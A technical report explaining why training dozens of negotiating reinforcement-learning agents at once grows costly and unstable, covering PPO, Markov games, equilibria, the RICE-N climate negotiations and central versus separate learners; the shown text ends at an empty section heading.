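# Training dozens of negotiating agents at once: why cost and instability grow, and what has been tried

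## Negotiation among learning agents: the basic terms

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several software agents learn by trial and error in an environment that all of them affect. Negotiation is one of its more difficult applications because each agent makes and answers offers on its own behalf, and how well it does depends on what the others have learned to accept. This is manageable with two agents, but with dozens, training costs more and often becomes unstable.

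In all-pairs negotiation, as this report uses the term, every agent makes an offer to every other agent in each round. The example here has n = 27 agents, so each agent makes 26 offers per round. Looking first at one agent learning alone makes it easier to understand what happens when all 27 learn at once.

### One buyer who learns to haggle

Suppose a program has to buy a machine that is worth 100 to its owner, from a seller whose lowest acceptable price it cannot see. At each step the program receives an *observation* (the seller's latest asking price, the number of rounds left) and picks an *action*: name a price, accept the seller's price, or walk away. At the end it receives a *reward*, which is a single number, here 100 minus the price paid, or zero if it bought nothing. One complete haggle is an *episode*. The rule that turns observations into probabilities over actions is the *policy*,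 usually a neural network. Learning means adjusting the network's weights so that the *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode, rises on average. (Most work also multiplies later rewards by a discount factor a little below one, so that an early deal counts for more than a late one.)

The reward does not identify the right offer. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), the standard textbook, distinguishes reinforcement learning from supervised learning on this point. The buyer has to try prices and see the results, including prices that look poor, because a seller who refuses 60 in the first round may accept it in the ninth.

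Policy-gradient methods make the adjustment directly. After a batch of episodes they raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lower the probability of those that turned out worse. "Expected" needs a number, and a second network, the *critic*, supplies it by estimating the return from the current situation. Say the critic's estimate is 22 when the buyer offers 70 and the seller accepts. The reward is 30, so the offer has an *advantage* of +8 and becomes more likely next time. Had the buyer offered 50 and the seller walked out, the advantage would have been −22. In symbols, the weights θ move in the direction of the average of

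$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat{A}_t$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage.

The critic makes the training signal less noisy, but adds some bias while its own estimates are still wrong. It is not used to choose offers. Albrecht and colleagues compared one method without a critic to two methods with a critic on a small foraging task with one agent. Both critic-based methods reached the best possible score in every run within 60,000 steps, while the scores of the other method varied widely until the end.

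*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of those two methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Reusing one batch of episodes for several updates saves data, but with a plain policy gradient it often moves the policy much too far. PPO therefore divides the new probability of each action by the old one and clips this ratio. Suppose the old policy offered 70 with probability 0.30 and the offer had a positive advantage. With a clipping range of 0.2, the training objective stops rewarding any increase beyond 0.36 (0.30 × 1.2). If the advantage was negative, it stops rewarding any decrease below 0.24 (0.30 × 0.8).

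Clipping had a large effect in the original tests, which covered seven simulated robot tasks with three runs each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, training without any limit averaged −0.39, pulled down by one task on which the policy ended far worse than random. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Those tests involved single robots. When many agents train together, clipping restrains each agent's own policy, but small changes in 26 other policies can still add up to a big change in what an agent faces.

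*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports a tournament among different kinds of automated negotiator. Its learning agent is a small PPO policy, with two layers of 64 units, trained for 300,000 steps. The agent received a reward at the end of each episode that depended on the closing price. In each episode it faced one opponent from a pool of five fixed designs. A second version trained in a small market alongside one or two rivals on its own side, but these came from the same fixed pool, so only one agent was learning. Albrecht and colleagues reserve the term MARL for training the policies of multiple agents, which excludes both versions. Judging a claim about "multi-agent" negotiation therefore requires knowing how many of the agents were learning.

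### From one learner to n

The usual model for n learners is the *Markov game*, also called a stochastic game. It consists of:

- a set of n agents and a set of states, with probabilities for the starting state;
- for each agent i, a set of actions $A_i$ and a reward function $R_i$;
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, where $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ is the *joint action*, the combination of what all agents do at that step.

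At each step, every agent chooses its own action, the state changes depending on all the actions together, and each agent receives its own reward. For the 27 negotiators, the state would include the round, the offers on the table, the deals already closed and what each party has left to spend or sell. One agent's action is a bundle of 26 offers, and the joint action is all 27 bundles together. The next section covers how fast this grows with n.

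Agent i tries to maximise its expected return, which Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, write as $J_i(\pi)$, where π stands for the policies of all the agents together. Most of the difficulty arises because each agent's return depends on the other agents' policies as well as its own. With 27 agents, for example, a policy for agent 5 has a value only against particular policies for the other 26.

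Negotiators also rarely see the full state. Each has private information, such as the worst price it would accept, so a more exact model is a *partially observable* stochastic game, in which each agent receives only its own observation. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, notes that negotiators are typically unwilling to share information for fear of exploitation.

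How the agents' rewards relate to one another matters at least as much as the number of agents. In a *shared-reward* game all agents receive the same reward, like warehouse robots that each earn a point whenever any of them completes an order. In an *opposed* (zero-sum) game, such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. Negotiation is *mixed-motive*, because the parties' interests partly align and partly conflict. If a machine costs its seller 40 and is worth 100 to the buyer, both gain from a deal at any price in between, but a higher price gives more of that gain to the seller and less to the buyer. Albrecht and colleagues place market trading in this class and count such games among the most challenging in MARL. Even a wholly selfish agent has to leave its counterpart some of the gain, because, as *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) points out, the other side will accept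 an offer only if it is worth enough to them.

This is a problem for anyone looking for guidance on large n, because research on scaling mostly concerns teams. *Scaling Up Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large Agent Teams and Long-Horizon Tasks*, by Geng, Pateria and colleagues, reviews about 120 papers from 2015 to 2024 and frames the subject as collaborative problem-solving. Some of that work applies to negotiation, since the number of joint actions and the burden of simulating the agents grow in the same way whether or not the agents share a goal. But methods that divide a team reward among the members don't apply when each negotiator earns its own profit. Individual profit is also a less reliable sign of progress than a team score, because one negotiator's gain may be another's loss.

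### Offers, deals and kinds of negotiation

An *offer* is a proposed outcome, either a price or a value for each of several issues such as price, quantity and delivery date. *Acceptance* turns the latest offer into a *deal*. *Disagreement* occurs if the deadline passes without a deal or a party walks away before then. Each party then receives its *reservation value*, which *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies* (2021) defines as the utility of ending with no agreement. Chang sets this value to zero and discounts later deals, so a deal in round t is worth $\delta^{t-1}\sum_i w_i x_i$ to an agent, where $x_i$ is its share of issue i, $w_i$ is the weight it puts on that issue and δ is a discount factor.

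The rules of the exchange can decide who gains. If two parties are splitting a pie in a single round, the proposer has all the power, since the other party can only take the offer or get nothing. If there is a second round in which the other party proposes, the advantage switches to that party. An agent that learns to claim a large share may therefore have learned very little about bargaining except that it proposes last.

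*Bilateral* negotiation has two parties. In *multilateral* negotiation, three or more parties seek one agreement that binds them all. The most widely used protocol for multilateral negotiation is the stacked alternating offers protocol, which Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues presented in *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (2017). Agents take turns, and on each turn an agent makes a bid, accepts the most recent bid or walks away.

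In *concurrent* negotiation, by contrast, one agent conducts several negotiations at the same time, each of which could end in its own deal, and the outcome of one affects the value of the others. *Bargaining Chips Coordinating One to Many Concurrent Composite Negotiations* gives the example of a buyer, Bob, who needs to buy red, green and blue chips from three different sellers. If Bob needs the full set, a good price on red is worth little once the talks over blue have failed, so he has to coordinate all three negotiations while they are still running.

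Each of the 27 negotiators in the running example is in Bob's position, but with 26 counterparts instead of three. The term "27-agent negotiation" could also describe 27 parties negotiating a single treaty, but that is not the setting here. In other arrangements, agents approach one counterpart at a time. For example, the PPO agent in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) first selects a partner and then an offer for that partner, using a separate network output for each choice.

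### What would count as a solution

For a single buyer, the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. For several agents with different rewards there is generally no policy that is best whatever the others do, and researchers look for an equilibrium instead. A set of policies is a *Nash equilibrium* if no single agent can gain by changing only its own policy:

$$U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \le U_i(\pi) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i'$$

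where $U_i$ is agent i's expected return and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone else.

Albrecht and colleagues work through the game of Chicken, which translates easily into bargaining. In the bargaining version, each of two negotiators either holds firm or concedes. The first number in each cell is the row agent's payoff.

| | Other holds firm | Other concedes |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds firm** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
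| **Concedes** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

If one agent holds firm and the other concedes, neither can gain by switching alone, because the firm agent would drop from 7 to 6 and the conceding agent from 2 to 0. That gives two Nash equilibria, one in each agent's favour. In a third, each agent independently holds firm with probability one third and averages about 4.67. Mutual concession gives each agent 6 but is not an equilibrium, since either agent could hold firm and get 7. So an equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and when there are several, the agents may disagree about which one to settle on.

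A *correlated equilibrium* allows some coordination. For example, a mediator could pick one of the three cells other than mutual firmness, each with probability one third, and privately tell each agent its own part. An agent told to concede can work out that the other is equally likely to hold firm or concede. Conceding then yields 4 on average (half of 2 plus half of 6) and holding firm yields 3.5, so the agent follows the advice. An agent told to hold firm knows that the other will concede, so it also does best to follow the advice. Following the advice is therefore an equilibrium, and each agent averages 5, more than in the random equilibrium.

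Trained networks seldom satisfy the Nash condition exactly, so the practical target is an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by changing only its own strategy. Researchers can test for this by freezing every agent except one and training that agent to see how much it gains. Even when the gain is small, the agents' rewards can be far from those in a Nash equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues construct a game whose only Nash equilibrium gives each agent a reward of 100, but which also has an ε-Nash equilibrium, with ε = 1, that gives each agent a reward of 1.

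### Who sees what during training

There are three common ways to organise the learning. In *separate* training, also called decentralised training and execution, each agent learns from its own observations and rewards and treats the others as part of its environment. *Fully centralised* control uses one learner that receives every agent's observations and chooses the joint action. That learner needs a single reward to maximise, and Albrecht and colleagues warn that such a reward may be difficult or impossible to construct when the agents' interests differ. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes full centralisation as typical only of cooperative problems. *Centralised training with decentralised execution* combines elements of both. During training, a critic for agent i may use the full state and every agent's actions, $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$,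 while the policy, $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$, uses only that agent's observation $o_i$. The critic is not needed after training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the dominant approach to cooperative MARL. For negotiators, it requires someone with access to every party's private values during training, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but much harder among rival firms.

None of these arrangements has a fixed number of agents at which it stops working. Geng and colleagues argue that difficulty depends on both the number of agents and how strongly they affect one another, and that some benchmarks with fewer agents are for this reason harder to scale than others with more. The influence of the 27 negotiators on one another could be almost anywhere from weak to strong. If each has ample money and stock, and no deal changes the value of any other, they are holding many small,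 nearly unrelated negotiations. If each has a tight budget, a purchase from one counterpart reduces what the buyer can offer the other 25, and some of them will have to find other buyers.

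## Choosing a negotiation format and counting what it costs

How quickly training costs grow with the number of agents depends largely on who negotiates with whom. In one format, a single agent bargains with many others at once. In another, agents bargain across a market, as factories do with their suppliers and customers. In a third, all-pairs negotiation, every agent bargains with every other. A lone buyer facing 26 sellers makes 26 offers per round, while 27 agents in all-pairs negotiation make 702.

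### One agent facing many

Bagga, Paoletti and colleagues trained a buyer to haggle with several sellers at once over a second-hand laptop (*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Concurrent Bilateral Negotiation*, 2020). Price was the only issue. The sellers and any rival buyers followed fixed strategies, so only one agent was learning and this was not strictly multi-agent reinforcement learning.

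The buyer negotiates separately with each seller. In each negotiation it observes seven numbers: how many sellers it is dealing with, how many rival buyers there are, the stage of this negotiation, the best offer so far, the time left, its own opening price and the most it is willing to pay. One part of the policy then picks a type of move, such as accepting, leaving or making a counter-offer, and another part sets the price of any counter-offer.

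The buyer's network needs only seven numbers whether there are three sellers or 26, so it stays the same size. The buyer runs it more often when there are more sellers, and the work per round grows in proportion to n − 1. This works because the buyer wants one laptop and doesn't mind who sells it. Bob, who needs chips of three colours from three sellers, would also have to track which colours he had already secured.

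Bagga and colleagues ran 500 simulations of CONAN, an existing hand-designed strategy, and trained a network to imitate it. They then trained the network further with reinforcement learning over another 500 simulations and tested it on 100 more. The results below are for sellers who concede as time passes, with a 60% overlap between the prices that buyers and sellers would accept.

| Buyer | Average utility of its deals | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
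|---|---|---|
| CONAN | 0.27 | 80.8% |
| Imitation only | 0.27 | 80.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.29 | 87.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | −0.38 | 64.5% |

Utility is 1 if the buyer pays its opening price and 0 if it pays its maximum. For a buyer that opens at 300 and will go up to 500, a utility of 0.29 means paying 442, and −0.38 means paying 576, well above its limit. The buyer that learned from scratch closed its deals in under a second on average, compared with 68 seconds for the pre-trained one, because it conceded far too much. It had only 500 simulations to learn from, so the comparison shows how much training time pre-training saves, but not how well the other buyer would have done with longer training.

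The improvement over CONAN is less clear. The 0.02 gain in utility is smaller than the reported spread of about 0.04. The share of negotiations ending in a deal rose by six percentage points here, but by less than one point when the price ranges overlapped completely. The choice of teacher also mattered. A buyer that began by imitating a weaker strategy, with a utility of 0.18, reached only 0.21 after reinforcement learning.

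Bagga and colleagues trained and tested their learning buyer only in markets of 8, 10 or 12 agents. They chose these sizes after simulating markets of 8 to 50 agents with CONAN and finding that small markets produced the most deals. Their results are therefore evidence about one learner among roughly ten agents.

Negotiating with many counterparts is much harder when the value of one deal depends on the others. Suppose a buyer wants exactly 10 units of a product and can split the purchase among several sellers. If each negotiation can end in any of 10 quantities or in no deal, three negotiations have 11³ = 1,331 combined outcomes, and 26 have about 1.2 × 10²⁷. An agent that tries to list them all quickly runs out of memory as negotiations are added.

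Entrants met this problem in the main league of the 2025 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, an annual contest between negotiating programs. One agent faced several counterparts in turn, and its score depended on the combination of deals it made. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) reports that the memory needed for combined outcomes was the biggest challenge. Two agents, RUFL and SAC Agent, tied for first place with a score of 0.399. RUFL searched a tree of possible future deals to a limited depth. SAC Agent avoided the combinations by treating each deal as if no more would follow, and used reinforcement learning only to decide how fast to concede.

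### Markets with many buyers and sellers

The competition's Supply Chain Management League has many agents on both sides of each negotiation. Each agent runs a factory that buys inputs, turns them into products and sells the products. Fixed contracts for raw materials and final products drive the market. Every simulated day, the agents negotiate prices and quantities with their suppliers and customers, and they pay penalties if they don't meet their obligations. The aim is to make as much profit as possible.

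A factory's negotiations are closely linked. If it needs 10 units and asks five suppliers for 10 each, it may end up with 50, but if it asks each for two and three refuse, it will have only four. The league's two tracks differ in how far these links extend. In the OneShot track, products perish at the end of the day and each agent either buys or sells, so one day's profit has little effect on the next day's. In the Standard track, agents both buy and sell, can store products at a cost, and negotiate delivery dates.

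The number of negotiations depends on the shape of the supply chain. If 27 factories form three layers of nine, and each negotiates with every factory in the neighbouring layers, there are 162 pairs, compared with 351 if every factory negotiates with every other. Each extra layer of nine adds 81 pairs, so lengthening the chain increases the number of pairs linearly with the number of factories. Widening the layers increases it faster, since doubling each of the three layers to 18 factories quadruples the number of pairs to 648.

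Hand-designed agents won both tracks in 2025, when 20 teams qualified, 11 in OneShot and nine in Standard. Aydoğan and colleagues report that, for the second year in a row, the winners relied on rules specific to the game rather than complex models of their opponents. The Standard winner, AS0, set its minimum prices from expected production and storage costs so that each contract would add to its profit. It scored 1.009, ahead of the previous year's winner at 0.992. In OneShot, the top four agents scored between 1.0892 and 1.0915, and the previous year's winner scored highest. In earlier competitions since 2020, every finalist had been able to beat the previous year's winner, so progress seems to have slowed.

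These results do not support the idea that learned agents have an easy advantage in concurrent negotiation, but they do not test it directly either, because entrants could build on the published code of earlier agents, while the organisers introduced standard environments for reinforcement learning only in 2025. Each team also developed its agent separately before the tournament, so the scores show how finished agents perform against one another, not whether dozens of them can learn together.

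### All pairs: the RICE-N climate negotiations

*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (2022) introduced RICE-N, the closest match to the example of 27 negotiators. RICE-N simulates 27 regions with separate economies and a shared climate. An episode has 20 steps, each covering five years. At every step, each region decides how much of its output to save, how far to cut its emissions (its *mitigation rate*), how much to trade and what tariffs to charge. Emissions from all regions raise the global temperature, which reduces every region's output. Each region's reward depends on its own consumption. Since a region pays for its own emissions cuts but all 27 benefit, each would prefer to leave the cuts to the others.

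The regions negotiate before they act. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes the bilateral version of the process, which repeats at every five-year step:

1. *Propose.* Each region sends every other region a pair of mitigation rates: the rate it promises for itself and the rate it requests in return.
2. *Evaluate.* Each region accepts or rejects every proposal it has received.
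3. *Act.* Each region must adopt at least the highest mitigation rate in any of its accepted deals. It then makes its economic decisions for the next five years.

Agents can't break their deals because the simulation uses an *action mask*, which sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero. For example, if mitigation rates run from 0 to 9 and region 5 has agreed to minimum rates of 2, 4 and 7 in three deals, it can choose only 7, 8 or 9.

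All 27 regions use the same network weights. The inputs include the region's index, so the network can learn different behaviour for different regions. It has a separate output for each part of the action. Training uses either PPO or advantage actor-critic, a related method without PPO's clipping.

In *Exploring Global Climate Cooperation through AI*, Marjou, Braud and Fromentoux (2023) measured the effect of negotiation by training the 27 regions from scratch five times with it and five times without, for 40,000 episodes each time.

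| | Without negotiation | With negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature rise after 100 years (°C) | 5.8 ± 0.2 | 3.0 ± 0.3 |
| Collective reward | 165.5 ± 0.5 | 152.9 ± 3.4 |

Negotiation nearly halved the warming, but it also lowered the regions' combined reward by about 8% and made that reward vary about seven times as much from run to run. No region gained, and individual losses ranged from zero to 27%. This is puzzling because each region was learning to maximise its own reward and could reject every proposal. Marjou and colleagues could not identify what led the regions to accept lower rewards.

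### How much of the agreement was learned?

The protocol's rules may account for most of the emission cuts. Renting, Wozny and colleagues (2023), in *AI4GCC*, entered a competition to design better negotiation protocols for RICE-N and noticed that the bilateral protocol performed better after one episode of training than after long training. Their explanation is that each region has so many proposals in play that at least one accepted deal is likely to contain a high mitigation rate. The mask then holds the region to its most demanding deal, so random behaviour is enough to produce large emission cuts.

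A rough calculation shows how strongly this depends on n. Each of the 27 regions sends 26 proposals and receives 26, so it has 52 chances to become committed. Suppose untrained regions choose among ten mitigation rates at random and accept half of all proposals. Each proposal then has a 5% chance of committing the region to the highest rate, and the chance that at least one of the 52 does is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. With four regions, each region has only six proposals, and the chance is 26%. Under this protocol, adding agents makes the climate result look better even if none of them has learned anything.

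Renting and colleagues used this in the competition by entering three versions of the protocol, each trained for one episode. They acknowledged that doing so was not in the spirit of the contest.

Renting and colleagues also found that regions had no effective way to punish one another for failing to cut emissions. In an experiment with 1,000 simulations per condition, regions facing a fixed tariff from all others earned about the same rewards as regions facing no tariffs, with no significant difference. In the reward formula, a tariff lowers the consumption of the region that imposes it and leaves the exporter's consumption unchanged. Restricting trade didn't work as a punishment either, since every region's reward rose when trade stopped. They concluded that any apparently learned negotiation was probably due to random behaviour, favourable masking or both.

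The Orange results are open to the same doubt because they come from the default protocol with the same kind of mask. Purely random behaviour is less likely after 40,000 episodes, but the comparison with no negotiation cannot separate the effect of learning from that of the mask. Separating them would require running untrained regions under the same mask and measuring how much of the 2.8-degree difference remained.

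A revised version of RICE-N appeared in 2025, with two of the critics, Wozny and Acar, as co-authors. In *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*, Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2025) compared a baseline without negotiation with bilateral negotiation and with a climate club, whose members agree on a minimum mitigation rate and charge outsiders a tariff. Both formats significantly reduced warming, with a small drop in production, and spread the cost of emission cuts more evenly. But as Rawat notes, the 2025 paper does not specify what kind of equilibrium the regions reach. Its results describe what happened in training, and do not establish that no region could do better by changing its policy.

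Renting and colleagues argued that a simulation should let agents break deals but penalize them for it. Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, tried this in a smaller climate game with four identical countries, each with its own network. The table gives the range of collective rewards over three runs, before subtracting penalties. The rewards are negative because they represent costs, so higher is better. If all four countries had made the same fixed effort, the collective reward would have been −87.1.

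| Penalty for breaking a deal | Collective reward | What the countries did |
|---|---|---|
| None | −89.5 to −88.2 | Left much of the effort to others |
| Low | −85.9 to −85.1 | Broke 5 to 15 of 69 commitments |
| Medium | −85.6 to −85.3 | Kept all their commitments |
| High | −88.5 to −85.7 | Avoided ambitious commitments |

This is better evidence of learned negotiation than the masked version provides, because the countries could have broken their promises and their behaviour changed with the incentive to keep them. But it comes from only four agents and three runs per condition, and Moll-Elsborg and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept.

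### Counting offers and actions

With n agents, a round of all-pairs negotiation has n(n − 1) offers, which comes to 12 for four agents, 702 for 27 and 35,532 for 189. Going from 27 to 189 multiplies the number of agents by seven and the number of offers by about 51.

The number of possible actions grows much faster. In the four-country game, an offer consists of a promise and a request, each of which can be 0, 0.5 or 1, so an agent has nine possible offers for each counterpart. With n agents, each agent has n − 1 counterparts and can therefore combine its offers in 9ⁿ⁻¹ ways. That is 9³ = 729 combinations for four agents and about 6.5 × 10²⁴ for 27.

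These figures are for one agent. The joint action contains every agent's offers, so it has 9 to the power n(n − 1) possibilities, which is about 280 billion for four agents and roughly 10⁶⁷⁰ for 27. Each agent also has to accept or reject n − 1 incoming offers, which it can do in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, or about 67 million for 27 agents.

A network that assigned a probability to each of 6.5 × 10²⁴ combinations would need that many outputs. The usual solution is to give the network a separate group of outputs for each counterpart. For the 27 negotiators, that means 26 groups of nine probabilities, or 234 numbers in total. The agent draws one offer from each group, and the probability of the whole bundle is the product of the 26 individual probabilities:

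$$\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i) = \prod_{j \ne i} \pi_{ij}(a_{ij} \mid o_i)$$

where $a_{ij}$ is agent i's offer to agent j and $o_i$ is what agent i observes. Policy-gradient methods use the logarithm of this probability, which turns the product into a sum of 26 terms:

$$\log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i) = \sum_{j \ne i} \log \pi_{ij}(a_{ij} \mid o_i)$$

The number of outputs therefore grows as 9(n − 1) instead of 9ⁿ⁻¹. Connecting a final hidden layer of 64 units to 234 outputs takes 14,976 weights, which is very few by current standards.

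| | n = 4 | n = 27 | n = 189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers by one agent | 3 | 26 | 188 |
| Offers by all agents | 12 | 702 | 35,532 |
| Ways for one agent to combine its offers | 729 | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷⁹ |
| Network outputs for one agent's offers, with a separate group per counterpart | 27 | 234 | 1,692 |

The agent can still make any of the 6.5 × 10²⁴ combinations of offers, but it now draws each offer independently of the others, given what it has observed. The next section covers what this loses. With separate outputs, the network never has to list the combinations, so their number alone does not make training impossible. The agent still has to learn from experience which combinations are good.

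### Four costs to keep apart

When a paper describes training as too expensive, the obstacle could be the simulator, the networks, the memory or the number of episodes. Three of these determine how long a run takes. Leaving aside the time spent updating the weights, and assuming that nothing runs in parallel, the total is roughly

$$T \approx E \times S \times (c_{\text{sim}} + n\,c_{\text{net}})$$

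where E is the number of episodes, S the number of steps per episode, $c_{\text{sim}}$ the time the simulator needs for one step and $c_{\text{net}}$ the time one agent's network needs to choose an action. Memory is a separate limit. A run that needs more than the machine has will fail however much time is available.

Simulation can take up most of the training time even when there are few agents. In *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lassen, Agriesti and colleagues (2026) used a climate model that took about 0.4 seconds per call. They could train four agents with it directly, but not ten agents with a wider range of actions. Replacing the climate model with a neural network trained to imitate it cut the average time for a step of the whole environment from 0.218 to 0.0016 seconds. At those speeds, simulation alone for 40,000 episodes of 20 steps would take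 about 48 hours with the climate model and about 21 minutes with the network. A faster simulator helps in the same way whether or not the agents negotiate, but it doesn't reduce the number of offers.

The networks' work, by contrast, depends on negotiation. In RICE-N, 27 regions go through three stages at each of 20 steps, which requires 1,620 decisions per episode and nearly 65 million over 40,000 episodes. Each decision also gets larger as n rises, because the network needs outputs for more counterparts. With nine possible offers per counterpart, the networks of all 27 agents produce 6,318 probabilities in each proposal stage. For 189 agents the figure is 319,788. Sharing weights makes it easier for a graphics processor to handle many agents at once, but it doesn't reduce these numbers, because the network still has to make a decision for every agent.

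Sharing weights saves memory because the machine stores one network instead of 27, but the stored experience may take up far more space than the weights. In the four-country game, every agent observes all the proposals. If 27 agents did the same, with two numbers per offer, each would receive 1,404 numbers per round. Storing a separate copy for every agent takes about 150 kilobytes per round at four bytes per number. With 189 agents it takes about 54 megabytes, roughly 350 times as much, though keeping one common copy for all 189 would reduce this to less than 0.3 megabytes. If each agent saw only the offers addressed to it, the input for each of the 27 agents would fall from 1,404 numbers to 52, but an agent would not see what the others were offering one another.

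The number of episodes is the hardest of the four to predict, because it can't be calculated from n. Marjou and colleagues found that 10,000 episodes gave much the same results as 40,000, so they used 10,000 in later experiments to save energy. That finding applies to one set of rules, under which the mask may have left the regions little to learn. A protocol that rewards careful bargaining could need many more episodes with the same 27 agents. The number also depends on how noisy the rewards are and how quickly the other agents change their behaviour.

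These computing demands multiply, so it is risky to extrapolate from a successful run with 27 agents. Marjou and colleagues report that they could not easily simulate 100 to 200 regions in a reasonable training time, and they hoped that grouping regions into clubs would make this possible. With 200 regions, each round would have 39,800 offers, about 57 times as many as with 27. If the agents also needed ten times as many episodes to learn, the networks would produce about 570 times as many offers over the whole run.

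## One central learner or many separate ones

MARL papers often justify training agents separately with a counting argument:

1. If each of n agents has k actions, there are kⁿ joint actions.
2. A central learner, which chooses the joint action for all the agents, must store a value or a probability for each one.
3. It must also try them, or a good share of them, to find out which work.
4. Central learning therefore fails as n grows, and the agents should learn separately.

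Twenty-seven agents with nine actions each have about 5.8 × 10²⁵ joint actions, and Carmona and Laurière (2026) point out in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* that a full table of values would need that many entries for every state. A neural network doesn't need a separate entry for each joint action, so storage alone doesn't rule out a central learner. Carmona and Laurière add that exploring joint actions can still take a lot of data, and that how the difficulty depends on the number of agents varies with the model and the algorithm. The argument against a central learner also depends on separate learners doing better, which they may not, even with two agents.

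### The Climbing game

In *Is an Exponentially Growing Action Space Really That Bad?*, De Kock, Pretorius and Shock (2025) tested the argument by comparing a central PPO learner with separate PPO learners. One of their tests was the Climbing game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions and both receive the reward assigned to that pair of actions.

| | Column agent: 1 | Column agent: 2 | Column agent: 3 |
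|---|---|---|---|
| **Row agent: 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row agent: 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row agent: 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, but separate learners are unlikely to find it. At the start of training, both agents choose roughly at random. The row agent's three actions then earn −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7 on average, and the column agent's earn −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, so both agents drift towards action 3. Once the column agent mostly plays 3, the row agent does better with action 2, which earns 6 instead of 5. The column agent then also does better with action 2, which earns 7 instead of 6. They stay there because an agent that tries action 1 alone gets −30.

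Researchers call the outcome worth 11 a *shadowed equilibrium*, because the penalties around it make each agent's action look bad on average. If the column agent divides its choices between actions 1 and 2, it must play 1 more than 73% of the time for action 1 to be the row agent's best choice. A central learner avoids the problem by trying the pair (1, 1) as a single option and seeing that it earns 11. In the experiment, only the central learner found this outcome.

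### Central learners with more agents

De Kock and colleagues built two *array games* to test whether this advantage lasts as n grows, with 2 to 7 agents and 2 to 8 actions per agent. One game reproduces the trap in the Climbing game, and the other tests how well learners explore. They trained the learners for between 1 million and 200 million steps. Given enough steps, the central learner overtook the separate learners and converged to the best joint action. The separate learners searched about as well as the central one in the exploration game, so the central learner's main advantage was escaping the trap.

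The largest of these games has 8⁷ joint actions, or about 2.1 million. One million steps are too few to try each of them once, but 200 million allow about 95 tries each. The experiment therefore shows that a central learner can handle exponential growth while it still has enough steps to try every joint action. Ten agents would have about 1.1 billion joint actions, over five times the experiment's maximum of 200 million steps.

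The central learner did worse on larger benchmarks, though none of them had more than five learning agents. It was competitive in Level-Based Foraging, where a few agents collect food on a grid. In Robotic Warehouse and in SMAX, a set of combat tasks based on StarCraft, it learned too slowly and needed too much memory. The memory problem was worst in SMAX, where each agent has more actions. If five agents have ten actions each, a central policy that lists every joint action needs 100,000 outputs, while five separate policies need 50 in total.

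A central policy can also have a separate group of outputs for each agent, but this may bring back the trap. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) ran nine algorithms on the Climbing game, repeated 25 times per episode for a best possible total of 275. Two central learners that treated each joint action as a single option consistently reached 275. A third had the same information but drew each agent's action independently, and it consistently stopped at 175, or 7 per round. Bhustali and colleagues suspect that the independent draws caused the lower score. Independent outputs adjust each agent's action probabilities without regard to the other agent's action, whereas a joint policy can make the second agent's action depend on the first's.

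How much this matters depends on the task. Bhustali and colleagues also trained agents to maintain a system of four components, with one agent per component, and compared the results with a near-optimal central plan. When agents chose separately, their costs averaged 0.3% above the plan's if the system needed all four components to work, and 10.3% above if it needed only one. For the central learner with independent outputs, the increases were 0.3% and 6.8%. If one component is enough, a repair by one agent makes the others' repairs unnecessary, so each agent's best action depends heavily on what the others do.

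Joint actions can be hard to explore even with two agents if there are many states. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif and Atif, 2026), two predators chase two prey on a grid, and each team has only 25 joint actions. On a 5 × 5 grid there are about 280,000 states, so a team's table of values has about 7 million entries. On an 8 × 8 grid there are 11.3 million states and over 280 million entries, but training lasted at most 40 million steps. Choosing the best joint action cut the time to catch the prey by 42% in one setting on the small grid. It did not help in any setting on the larger grid, where the agents had mostly never tried the best joint action. One predator could catch prey alone, so a central learner might help more in tasks that require teamwork.

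In all these experiments, the centrally controlled agents were on the same side. Rival negotiators have no common goal, and training them to maximise their total profit would not teach them to bargain. The machine in the earlier example brings a total gain of 60 whether it sells for 50 or 90, so a central learner that maximises the total would learn which deals to make but not what price to hold out for.

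### How many samples it takes to find an equilibrium

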